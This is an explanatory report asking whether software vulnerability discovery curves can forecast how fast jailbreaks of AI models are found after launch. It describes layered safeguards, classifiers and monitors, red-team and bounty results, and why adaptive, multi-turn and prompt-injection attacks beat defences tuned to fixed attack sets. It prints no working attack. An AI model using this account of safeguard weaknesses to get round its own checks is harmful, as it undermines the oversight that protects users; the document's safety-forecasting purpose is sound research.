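# Can software vulnerability discovery models predict how fast jailbreaks are found after an AI model is launched?

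## Jailbreaks, safeguards and testing before and after launch

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer built safeguards to block, such as help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. Developers ask people to look for jailbreaks before they launch a model, and after launch far more people look for them. Ordinary software has been tested in a similar way for decades. Its makers test a program, release it, and learn about the flaws they missed from whoever finds them. Some security engineers have fitted curves to the dates of those discoveries to forecast the next ones. Whether such curves would also work for jailbreaks matters because developers decide when to launch partly on how hard they think a model is to break.

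Safeguards are the measures that keep an AI model from giving users harmful help. Developers layer several kinds so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a typical set. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories, flags conversations that touch on cybersecurity or biology. A slower, more careful model then reads what the classifier flagged and blocks dangerous answers. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these safeguards can lose access.

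Classifiers make mistakes, so developers set them to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that some jailbreaks unblock only requests within this margin. In these cases the safeguard has failed, but the model has produced nothing dangerous. Anyone counting jailbreaks has to decide whether to include them.

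A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests in a domain. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because the attacker does not have to start again for each request. The line between the two is partly convention. When outside testers attacked GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated a technique as universal if it drew forbidden output on several test examples, and only afterwards tried it on longer tasks. Severity is separate from breadth. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a scale for rating severity in November 2026.

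The rest of the vocabulary comes from software security. A vulnerability is a software defect that lets an attacker get past a security measure, and a patch is the change that closes it. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws under set rules. OpenAI (2026) already pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, double the earlier reward. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggested that bounties could help with AI safeguards much as vulnerability disclosure makes ordinary software safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

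Jailbreaks differ from software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says are generally easier to find and patch. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the flaw for good, but stopping a jailbreak often requires training a new classifier, which works most of the time and makes something else worse. Anthropic's fix for one reported technique blocked it in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

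### What developers report before launch

A pre-release robustness estimate is a developer's conclusion, based on testing before launch, about how hard a model is to jailbreak. It uses several kinds of numbers that measure rather different things.

The easiest measure to produce is a success rate on a fixed set of attacks. The developer collects attacks, runs them against the model and counts how many succeed. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new model refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported the same kind of measure when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. These rates are useful for comparing two models on the same attacks,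 but they don't directly measure how long it would take someone to invent a new attack.

Expert time comes closer to that. It is how long a skilled team attacking the full system takes to find its first universal jailbreak. The Decoder reported that UK AISI needed six hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, also of UK AISI, said the times for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over half a year. His team had broken every system it tried.

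Testers often fail, and the developer then reports how many hours they spent trying. Fable 5's public bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SC Media, citing the model's system card, reported that those hours covered about 100,000 attempts and yielded two jailbreaks, each specific to one task. The public bounty's jailbreak count therefore depends on whether task-specific jailbreaks are included. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions yielded nothing.

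Developers also search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics chip to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, with the safeguards switched on. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

That last zero covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about and had just worked to stop. UK AISI was testing the same model's safeguards and found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it heard about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A developer that fixes every reported jailbreak will have no known jailbreaks open at launch, whether its safeguards are strong or weak. The number of jailbreaks testers found,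 and how quickly they found them, is therefore much better evidence of the safeguards' strength than the number still open.

### Why these estimates can be too optimistic

Testers are few and have little time compared with a model's users. Four outside organisations red-teamed GPT-5.6 for a little over a month. For an earlier bounty on Anthropic's classifiers, MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* quotes the company's figures of 183 active participants and more than 3,000 hours over two months. These are serious efforts by the field's standards, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one person in ten thousand out of a hundred million spent a single hour trying to break it, the total would be 10,000 hours, ten times the hours spent on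 Fable 5's public bounty. Most of those people would be much less skilled than a hired expert, but some would be as skilled.

Known techniques also dominate the tests. A fixed attack set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, while real attackers adapt to the defences they meet. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences which looked robust against a fixed set have repeatedly failed once attackers tuned their attacks to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports one measurement of this gap for prompt injection, a related problem in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Defences that let through few of the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. Part of that gap comes from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420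 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked for being vulnerable. The model was also small, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

Even a good test covers only some of the ways people use a model. Attacks can run over one message or many, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that single-message results failed to predict many-message results in all six models it examined. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best variant of an attack method failed on some forbidden requests that other variants could unlock, so a developer that blocks only the best variant may leave those requests open to the others. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that robustness in a model's standard operating state may not carry over to other states, even when the attack stays the same. None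 of these papers shows how large the resulting error is in tests of a full commercial stack of safeguards, but all point to weak spots that a single success rate would not reveal.

An estimate based on pre-launch testing may describe a different system from the one released, because developers keep changing safeguards until launch and sometimes after it. After UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check how well the final set-up held because the version it received had a configuration problem. According to SC Media, one outside team spent 20 hours testing Fable 5's safeguards on a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

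This last mismatch can also make an estimate too pessimistic. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluation on the bare model, without the classifiers that protect it in production. Its outside testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time which messages the classifiers had flagged, which no ordinary attacker can do. They could also keep trying, whereas an outsider who triggers too many flags may lose their account. Six hours of expert work with this access might correspond to many more hours without it. Pre-launch figures therefore don't always err in the developer's favour, and a method for correcting them has to allow for errors in both directions.

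### What changes at launch

The number of people trying to jailbreak a model rises as soon as it launches, and their reasons become more varied. Anthropic expected adversaries, including people who could make money from cyberattacks, to have strong motives to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Others want a bounty or a reputation, or are curious. A wide safety margin also blocks some legitimate requests from ordinary programmers, which gives them a reason to look for a way round it. These groups search in different places, and only some of them report what they find.

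Before launch, a tester who discovers a jailbreak technique tells the developer. After launch, the finder may post it, sell it or keep it private, and once it is public, others can use it with far less effort than it took to discover. The channels for telling the developer are also patchy, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that outside researchers need much better ones. The public record therefore includes only some of the jailbreaks that people find.

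After launch, OpenAI continues its automated search for jailbreaks, and it reproduces, fixes and retests those that people report. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to study new attacks. Each fix changes the system that outsiders are attacking, so a plot of jailbreaks against time since launch combines finds from a series of slightly different systems under one name.

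Neither company claims that its testing rules out further jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 would probably be found eventually. Even a report of one narrow jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model three days after launch.

### Counting finds: curve, rate and censoring

A small invented example can introduce three statistical ideas that help in thinking about jailbreak discovery. Suppose a team spends 300 hours attacking a model before launch. It finds five distinct narrow jailbreaks, after 10, 25, 60, 130 and 290 hours of work, and no universal one.

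The discovery curve plots the number of distinct finds against hours of testing. It is at three after 60 hours and five after 300. A second report of a technique the team already has does not raise the curve.

The slope of the curve is the discovery rate, the expected number of new finds per unit of time or effort at a given moment. The team made three finds in the first 60 hours, one every 20 hours, and two in the remaining 240, one every 120 hours. The easy jailbreaks seem to be running out, but five finds are weak evidence of that. If the true rate had never changed, three or more of the five would still have come in the first 60 hours about 6% of the time.

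The developer then launches the model, and outsiders spend 12,000 hours looking for jailbreaks in the first week. If they keep finding one per 120 hours, they will find 100 that week. If the rate keeps falling, they will find fewer, perhaps far fewer. The weekly count is the number of finds per hour multiplied by the hours worked that week, so it can jump at launch even while each hour yields less than before. A forecast needs both numbers, and after launch the hours are harder to learn.

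The third idea applies to the universal jailbreak, where the quantity of interest is the effort spent before the first success. The team stopped before finding one, so it knows only that the first universal jailbreak takes more than 300 hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. A model that would have been jailbroken at hour 310 and one that would have lasted until hour 30,000 leave the same record before launch. If outsiders are as good as the testers and carry on from where they stopped, the first model is jailbroken within ten minutes of launch and the second lasts about two and a half weeks.

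Recording a censored result of 300 hours as the time to the first jailbreak understates the strength of both models. Discarding the test is worse, because an average over the remaining tests would include only models that were jailbroken.

Software engineers have formulas for how vulnerability discoveries accumulate over time, such as the logistic model, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Can such a formula, fitted to the jailbreaks found in testing or in the first weeks of use, forecast how fast jailbreaks will be found after launch? If so, can the forecast correct the estimate that the developer made before launch, so that 300 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak can be used to predict what the public will find?

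## Mathematical models of how vulnerabilities are found over time

A vulnerability discovery model is a formula for the number of vulnerabilities found in a product as a function of time or effort. Such models grew out of software reliability growth models, which engineers had long used to decide when to stop testing ordinary software. Testers fitted a curve to the number of defects they had found and used it to estimate how many remained. A vulnerability is one kind of defect, and in the early 2000s security researchers began to apply these models to vulnerabilities.

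Borrowing the curves has risks. *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (Alhazmi and Malaiya, 2005) notes that testing inside a company is fairly well defined, whereas outsiders find a significant fraction of vulnerabilities. How hard those outsiders look depends on how popular the product is at the time, and some of them want to exploit what they find. Each model therefore assumes something about the effort spent looking for vulnerabilities, even when its formula has no term for it.

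In the formulas below, Ω(t) is the discovery curve and ω(t) is the discovery rate. Both are expected values, and actual finds arrive irregularly. Modellers usually treat finds as a Poisson process, in which they occur independently at an average rate ω. Under this assumption, if the curve predicts four finds next month, the actual number will be between one and seven about 93% of the time.

### Curves that level off and curves that keep rising

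The exponential model starts from the simplest assumptions. A product has N flaws, all equally easy to find. Testers work at a steady pace, fix whatever they find and introduce nothing new. The discovery rate is then proportional to the number of flaws left:

ω = λ(N − Ω), which gives Ω(t) = N(1 − e^(−λt))

Here λ is the chance per unit of time that testers find any given remaining flaw. With N = 60 flaws and λ = 0.05 per month, they find three a month at first, half the total by month 14 and 57 by month 60, as the curve flattens towards N.

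Goel and Okumoto devised this model for ordinary defects. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, applied it to vulnerabilities to find out whether finding and patching them uses them up. If it does, the discovery rate should fall. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that the rate stays constant for long periods, which would happen if there were so many flaws that patching barely reduced their number.

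Rescorla also tried something cruder, a straight line through the rate itself, measured in three-month periods:

ω(t) = bt + K, which gives Ω(t) = bt²/2 + Kt

This linear model is a trend line that isn't based on any theory of how people find flaws. It is useful for checking whether the discovery rate is rising (b above zero) or falling (b below zero). It makes little sense over long periods, because a positive b makes the rate rise forever and a negative b eventually makes it fall below zero.

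In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson of Cambridge University used an analogy with thermodynamics to derive a different curve. He kept the assumption that testers remove each flaw they hit and add no new ones, but let flaws differ in how often a test hits them. After t tests, the chance that the next one exposes a flaw is at most k/t for some constant k, and Anderson argued that real systems are close to this limit.

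The 1/t comes from flaws of middling difficulty. Take a flaw that each test hits with probability p. It survives t tests with a probability of about e^(−pt), so it adds about p·e^(−pt) to the chance that the next test exposes something. Easy flaws have probably gone already, and very hard ones add almost nothing. The contribution is largest when p = 1/t, and even then it is only about 0.37/t. A system with flaws of every difficulty always has some near that worst case, so its rate falls slowly, as 1/t, where the exponential model's rate would collapse. As a discovery model this becomes:

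ω(t) = k/(γt), which gives Ω(t) = (k/γ) ln(Ct)

The constant C comes from the integration, and the formula is undefined at t = 0. The term γ accounts for ordinary users finding flaws less efficiently than the maker's own testers. A forecaster could use γ to represent the same difference between an AI developer's outside testers and the public.

Under the 1/t rate, publishing the source code does not change the chance that the next test exposes a flaw. If publication makes every flaw c times easier to hit, the t tests already done count as ct tests, so the chance is c × k/(ct), which is still k/t. Anderson concluded that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, but he warned in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that most real systems deviate from these assumptions in important ways.

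Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic Poisson model has nearly the same shape but behaves properly at the start:

Ω(t) = β₀ ln(1 + β₁t)

In the logarithmic model, each vulnerability found cuts the discovery rate by a fixed percentage, about 12% if β₀ is 8. The rate never reaches zero, and the total number found has no upper limit. In the exponential model, each vulnerability found cuts the rate by a fixed amount, λ, so the rate eventually reaches zero. Alhazmi and Malaiya noted that the two models may give similar short-term projections but differ greatly in the long run.

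The predictions differ greatly if outsiders of equal skill add their 12,000 hours to the work of the invented red team, which found five narrow jailbreaks. The best-fitting exponential curve has a ceiling of about 5.8, so it predicts less than one further jailbreak. The logarithmic curve 1.19 ln(0.23t) passes very close to all five points and predicts four or five more. Holding the team's latest rate constant gives the earlier figure of 100. The logarithmic curve fits best here only because the invented gaps between finds roughly double each time. A real team with five finds would have little basis for choosing among these models.

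A single formula can cover both levelling off and growing without limit. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used a power law, in which the rate after n attempts (or n weeks) is Cn^(−α). C is the starting rate, and α reflects how much harder each new find is than the last. Adding up the finds between N₁ and N₂ gives:

S = C/(1 − α) × [N₂^(1−α) − N₁^(1−α)]

The total number of finds levels off if α is above 1, grows without limit if α is below 1, and grows logarithmically, as in Anderson's model, if α is exactly 1. Lohn and Jackson took α to be between 2 and 4 for a simple automated search and about 0.4 for bug bounty participants as a group. With their starting rate of about six finds a week, the bounty participants would make roughly 97 finds between the end of the first week and the end of the first year, and more than 400 within ten years. An automated search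 that starts at 85.5 finds a week with α = 3 would make at most 43 finds after its first week, however long it ran.

They concluded that a fast but uncreative search is good for clearing out flaws before release, because it soon runs out of flaws it can find. A creative search keeps finding more, for both defenders and attackers. No product has infinitely many flaws, so an α below 1 cannot hold forever.

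### The logistic model

None of these models describes a slow start while a system has few users. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray (2005) found three phases in the vulnerability records of operating systems. At first, vulnerabilities are found slowly because few people use the system and attackers are still learning how it works. Once the system becomes popular, finding its flaws brings the greatest rewards, and discoveries accumulate at a steady pace. Later, users and attackers move to a newer release, and discovery slows.

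The Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic model turns this story into one equation:

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

The factor B − Ω is the number of vulnerabilities not yet found, as in the exponential model. The factor AΩ represents the momentum that a product gains as the market accepts it. It is a little strange because it uses the number of vulnerabilities found so far as a substitute for popularity, and the equation has no term for the number of users.

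To solve it, put everything containing Ω on one side:

dΩ / [Ω(B − Ω)] = A dt

The left side splits into (1/B)(1/Ω + 1/(B − Ω)) dΩ. Integrating both sides gives:

ln[Ω/(B − Ω)] = ABt + constant

Taking exponentials, and writing the constant so that (B − Ω)/Ω = BCe^(−ABt), leads to the discovery curve:

Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

B is the total number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually find. A and B together determine how steeply the curve rises. C determines the starting value, which is B/(BC + 1) at t = 0, or close to 1/C. A larger C therefore means that the steep rise begins later.

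The rate AΩ(B − Ω) is small when Ω is near zero or near B. Its derivative with respect to Ω is A(B − 2Ω), which is zero at Ω = B/2. The rate therefore peaks when the number found reaches half the ceiling. The peak rate is AB²/4, and it occurs at time ln(BC)/(AB).

One of the curves that Alhazmi and Malaiya drew to illustrate the model has B = 60, A = 0.003 and C = 120. With time in months, the count starts below 0.01 and at first doubles about every four months, because AB is 0.18. It is still only about five at month 36. It reaches its midpoint of 30 near month 49, when the rate peaks at 2.7 vulnerabilities a month, and is about 52 by month 60. About 35 of the 60 vulnerabilities are found in the 15 months around the midpoint.

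The early part of a logistic curve gives very little information about where the curve will end. While Ω is small, B − Ω is almost the same as B, so the curve depends on AB and hardly at all on B alone. Suppose a second product has a ceiling of 600, with A = 0.0003 and the same C. By month 36 it has 5.4 finds against the first product's 5.0, a difference that no real record could show. By month 60 it has 243 against 52.

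Alhazmi and Malaiya addressed this by estimating B independently of the curve, multiplying the size of the program by the vulnerability density of similar software. Windows 95 had 50 known vulnerabilities in 15 million lines of code. At the same density, Windows 98, with 18 million lines, should have had 60, and Alhazmi and colleagues counted 66. The comparison has to be with the same kind of product, since the server system Windows NT 4.0 had about three times that density. An AI model has no obvious equivalent to lines of code.

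The curve flattens towards its ceiling, B, partly because few flaws remain and partly because people have lost interest in looking, and the formula cannot separate the two causes. An old product may therefore have reached B with many flaws still undiscovered.

The slow start doesn't always occur either. Windows XP, which users adopted quickly, had practically no learning phase, and its vulnerabilities accumulated linearly from release. An AI model that reaches hundreds of millions of people soon after launch looks more like Windows XP than Windows 95.

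In the logistic model, the discovery rate falls as a mirror image of its rise, an assumption that later researchers relaxed. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) includes two such variants in its taxonomy. The Weibull model is Ω(t) = N(1 − e^(−(t/s)^k)), where s stretches the time axis. With k = 1 it is the exponential model, and with k above 1 it gives an S-shaped curve whose two halves can differ. The folded model starts from a bell-shaped rate and folds the part that would fall before release back over the part after it, which suits products with little or no learning phase.

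### Replacing the calendar with effort

All the models so far can run on calendar time, and so they build in a guess about how many people are looking at each moment. If someone can measure the looking directly, the guess is unnecessary. Littlewood and colleagues had proposed measuring security by effort without specifying how to assess it. Alhazmi and Malaiya's answer was to count users. Malaiya, in *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, a set of lecture slides, defines the effort up to month n as:

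E = Σ Uᵢ × Pᵢ

Uᵢ is the number of internet users in month i, and Pᵢ is the product's market share. With 500 million people online and a share of 20%, a month adds 100 million user-months. Effort then replaces time in the exponential formula:

Ω = B(1 − e^(−λE))

The number of vulnerabilities found in a calendar month equals that month's usage multiplied by λ(B − Ω). The discovery curve therefore steepens when users arrive and flattens when they leave, which produces the S-shape without a separate formula.

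Malaiya's fitted values for Windows 98 are B = 37 and λ = 0.000505 per million user-months, which imply an initial rate of one vulnerability found per 54 million user-months. For Windows NT 4.0, a server system, B = 108 and λ = 0.003061, which imply one per three million. A month of use initially yielded about 18 times as many vulnerabilities on NT 4.0 as on Windows 98, a difference that the number of users alone would not have revealed.

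The weak point is the assumption that the effort spent finding flaws grows in proportion to use, so that a million office workers count the same as a million hobbyist hackers. The share of a chatbot's users who try to break it could easily change from month to month, for instance after a famous jailbreak or a new bounty. In *E-WBM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues later combined effort with the Weibull curve, which has a more flexible shape.

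A model can also use the time spent on each type of work. In *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (2022), Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues attacked OWASP Juice Shop, an imitation online shop deliberately built with vulnerabilities. They found 43 vulnerabilities in eight intervals of about five hours each. For each interval, they recorded how many seconds went to each of three activities: scanning with the automated tool ZAP (Z), intercepting web traffic with Burp Suite (S), and manual inspection (M). These times are the covariates, measured quantities that should help explain the number of vulnerabilities found.

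In their model, a flaw that is still hidden at the start of interval i has the following chance of discovery during it:

1 − (1 − h(i))^g(i), where g(i) = e^(β₁Zᵢ + β₂Sᵢ + β₃Mᵢ)

The baseline h(i) is the chance that a remaining flaw is found in interval i with no recorded activity, and g(i) works like a multiplier on exposure. If h is 0.2 and the activities bring g to 2, the chance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the same as over two intervals with no recorded activity. The fitted β values estimate how much each activity contributes. The discovery curve is the total number of flaws times the expected fraction found by each interval.

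The best version of the covariate model fit the finds far more closely than the logistic model, with a summed squared error of 0.89 against 34.3. The researchers held back the last interval to test prediction, and the squared error there was 0.09 for the covariate model and 5.6 for the logistic model. These differences are large but rest on very little data. The covariate model has at least five adjustable values, and the prediction test fitted it to seven intervals and tested it on one. The choice of baseline h also mattered a great deal, since one of the eight versions did worse than the logistic model on every measure.

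The effort figures add up to only 43 minutes, out of about 40 hours of work. For manual inspection, the researchers timed how long it took to navigate back to a vulnerability they had already found. For Burp Suite, they timed the tool until the vulnerability appeared. Intervals with more finds therefore tend to have more recorded effort, which makes effort seem to explain the finds better than it does. A red team using this method on jailbreaks would also need to log the hours in which it found nothing.

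### Why new finds become expensive

Fuzzing is automated testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. It is well suited to studying discovery curves because effort is just the number of inputs.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. LibFuzzer ran for six hours at a time, four times on each of 263 programs and 20 times on each of 25 benchmark programs with at least one known vulnerability. AFL ran on six larger projects, mostly for 96 hours. To estimate the effect of adding machines, Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by dividing every time stamp in their recordings by 512, as if one campaign had run faster. Real machines lose time coordinating with one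 another, so new finds would take more computing power than the researchers estimated.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. On the 25 benchmark programs, a linear fit to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Finding one more vulnerability in the same time could therefore require twice as many machines, and the next one twice as many again. By contrast, adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities again. In less than a minute, 512 machines found what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

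The second result was guaranteed, because dividing the time stamps by 512 shortens every search by that factor. The first result is evidence because it depends on the shape of the recorded curves. In effect, Böhme and Falk found that discoveries grew with the logarithm of effort, as in the models of Anderson and of Musa and Okumoto.

Their explanation treats each flaw as a species that a naturalist might collect. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different flaws after n inputs is:

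S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If all the pᵢ are equal, this is practically the exponential model again, and Böhme and Falk's law fails. Suppose instead that each halving of the odds covers the same number of flaws, so that as many have odds between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 as between one in a million and one in two million. Each doubling of n then finds about the same number of new flaws, and the curve is logarithmic. In one of their simulations, 1,000 species had difficulties spread evenly over 32 doublings, so each doubling of n should find about 31 more. Whether a discovery curve levels off soon or keeps rising slowly for years thus depends largely on how much the flaws differ in difficulty.

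If jailbreak discovery followed this pattern, the amount of effort would matter less than it seems to, because going from the 1,000 hours of Fable 5's public bounty to 10,000 hours of public effort is only 3.3 doublings.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the curve is not always smooth. In the software library libxml2, the amount of code that the fuzzer reached rose suddenly after a period of slow growth, and a three-month run showed two separate straight-line phases. A forecast from the first phase would have been too low. Second, the law holds only for the same fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, a practitioner who commented on the results, objected that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed, because better tools can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. People who look for jailbreaks change their methods all the time, and a new idea can make many hard-to-find jailbreaks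 easy to find at once.

### Releases that share code

A new version of a program usually keeps much of the old code, so the discovery curves of the two versions affect each other. Finds in Windows 98 slowed down and then picked up again when Windows XP came out. According to Alhazmi and colleagues, people examining XP were exposing flaws that it had inherited. Kim (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery in Mutiple Version Software Systems*, a master's thesis, called such late additions the superposition effect and built a model for them. In its basic form, the older version's curve has an extra term:

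Ω_old(t) = L₁(t) + α L₂(t − r)

L₁ and L₂ are the logistic curves of the old and new versions, r is the new version's release date, and α is the fraction of code they share. Malaiya puts α at 20% between two versions of the Apache web server and 84% between two versions of the MySQL database. If the new version comes out soon after the old one, the two humps in the discovery rate merge into one long hump. If it comes out late, the old version gets a second hump after its discovery rate seemed to have settled. For AI models, α would be something like the share of jailbreak techniques for a new model that also work on its predecessor.

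Constant revision can keep the total number of vulnerabilities found from leveling off. If a maker adds code at a steady rate, new flaws replace the patched ones and the pool never shrinks. With a steady number of people looking, the total found rises in a straight line. Malaiya's example is four Windows releases that together had 500 vulnerabilities between July 1998 and July 2009, about 45 a year. Jailbreak discoveries might follow the same pattern if a developer keeps changing its safeguards after launch, with each update closing some jailbreaks and opening others.

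Kim's α is a constant, although the overlap between versions ought to shrink as their code diverges. Singh, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software*, let it decay, using α(t) = λe^(−γ(t − r)), where λ is now the initial strength of the overlap and γ its rate of decay. They fitted the model to Windows XP and Windows Vista, with one α for each direction of influence. The decay is sensible, but the fitted numbers are hard to believe. The fitted ceiling for XP was 5,022 vulnerabilities, against 834 on record, which Singh and colleagues interpret as a long tail of undiscovered flaws. Yet each α is supposed to be a proportion, so it cannot exceed 1, and the fitted values start at 4.7 and 5.0. Under the fitted formula, discoveries in Vista led to 66 finds in XP during 2012, but their own data show only 31 XP vulnerabilities that year.

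## How well the models forecast real software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability discovery model can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Researchers test fit by adjusting a curve to match past discoveries as closely as possible, whereas they test forecasts by fixing the curve first and comparing it with later discoveries. A developer who wants to know what will happen after launch needs forecasts, but most of the early research tested only fit.

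### Fitting past discoveries

In an early comparison in 2005, Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted five models separately to public database records of 50 vulnerabilities in Windows 95, 88 in Windows XP and 118 in Red Hat Linux 6.2. They judged each fit with a chi-square test, which squares the gap between each actual total and the model's total, divides by the model's total and adds up the results. They rejected a model if its P-value, the probability of a sum at least that large if the model is right, was below 0.05.

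| Model | Windows 95 | Red Hat Linux 6.2 | Windows XP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.999999 | 0.996 | 0.918 |
| Rescorla's linear | 0.0035 | 0.915 | 0.99997 |
| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.925 | 0.955 |
| Logarithmic Poisson | 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.965 |
| Anderson's | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

Only the logistic model passed on all three systems. Vulnerability discoveries in Windows 95 had levelled off after almost nine years, completing an S-shaped curve that none of the other models can fit. Windows XP was much newer, and its discoveries had risen in nearly a straight line, which four of the five models can fit.

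The Windows XP results show that a model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. The fitted logistic curve had a ceiling of 107.5 vulnerabilities, which implied that about 20 remained to be found. The exponential curve fitted slightly better by P-value and had a ceiling of 5,629. Its ceiling was also about 5,629 for the other two systems, which suggests that the data contained almost no information about the ceiling and that the fitting software had stopped near its starting guess. Singh and colleagues had 834 XP vulnerabilities on record in their later work on XP and Vista. Differences in how databases count vulnerabilities can hardly explain a total almost eight times the logistic ceiling.

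The P-values also make the fits look better than they are. The chi-square test assumes that data points are independent, but each month's cumulative total includes every earlier month's finds. A smooth curve fitted to a running total will rarely stray far from it. Alhazmi and Malaiya warned that a model that fits well will not necessarily forecast well. In separate work, they found that forecasts improved as more data came in and when they limited the curve's values to a range based on earlier systems.

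### Whether vulnerabilities run out

Rescorla looked in four operating systems for depletion, a fall in the discovery rate as people find and patch flaws. Alhazmi and Malaiya report that the fitted trend was statistically significant for only one of the four, a version of Red Hat Linux. Rescorla concluded that the data did not support the claim that software quality had improved substantially.

New code can hide such a fall. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) avoided this problem by tracing vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD back to the version in which they first appeared. The study covered 15 versions over seven and a half years, and 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that time were already in the first version studied. Later code cannot add to these "foundational" vulnerabilities, and Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which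 they were reported was falling.

The same work showed that the stock of flaws shrinks slowly. Foundational code still made up 61% of OpenBSD at the end of the study, and people were still finding flaws in it. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both programs became less vulnerable with time, but not that today's developers necessarily write more secure code.

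A falling rate could also mean that fewer people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, a related server program. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing vulnerability fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, whereas fixes should have slowed if flaws were getting scarcer and harder to fix. A curve of fixes over time may therefore largely reflect how many people were working on them.

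It is still unclear whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities noticeably depletes the supply. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, contrasts the decline in OpenBSD with the lack of clear depletion in other mature software. It also cites an estimate that outsiders independently rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unpatched vulnerabilities each year. If that is right, most products contain far more flaws than anyone has found, and removing a few will barely change the rate of discovery.

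### Ozment's critique

In his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment (2007) argued that researchers were applying vulnerability discovery models carelessly. He said they used inaccurate data, did not check the models' assumptions, and often left terms undefined, including "vulnerability" itself.

There is no standard definition of a vulnerability, so counts differ between sources. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2012) gives the example of a memory flaw in Firefox 13, which appears as one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The paper tests the models on five data sets, each using a different definition. The models gave the best and most stable results on vulnerabilities that the software's maker had confirmed in an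 advisory.

Ozment's most serious objection was to the assumption that vulnerabilities are discovered independently of one another. In practice, someone who finds a new kind of mistake often looks for it elsewhere. Ozment assembled eight years of OpenBSD vulnerabilities, worked out when each one entered the code and, as accurately as possible, when someone detected it, and tested the assumption. It was false for some types of vulnerability. He merged clearly linked discoveries into single "detection events" and decided against applying a discovery model to the data.

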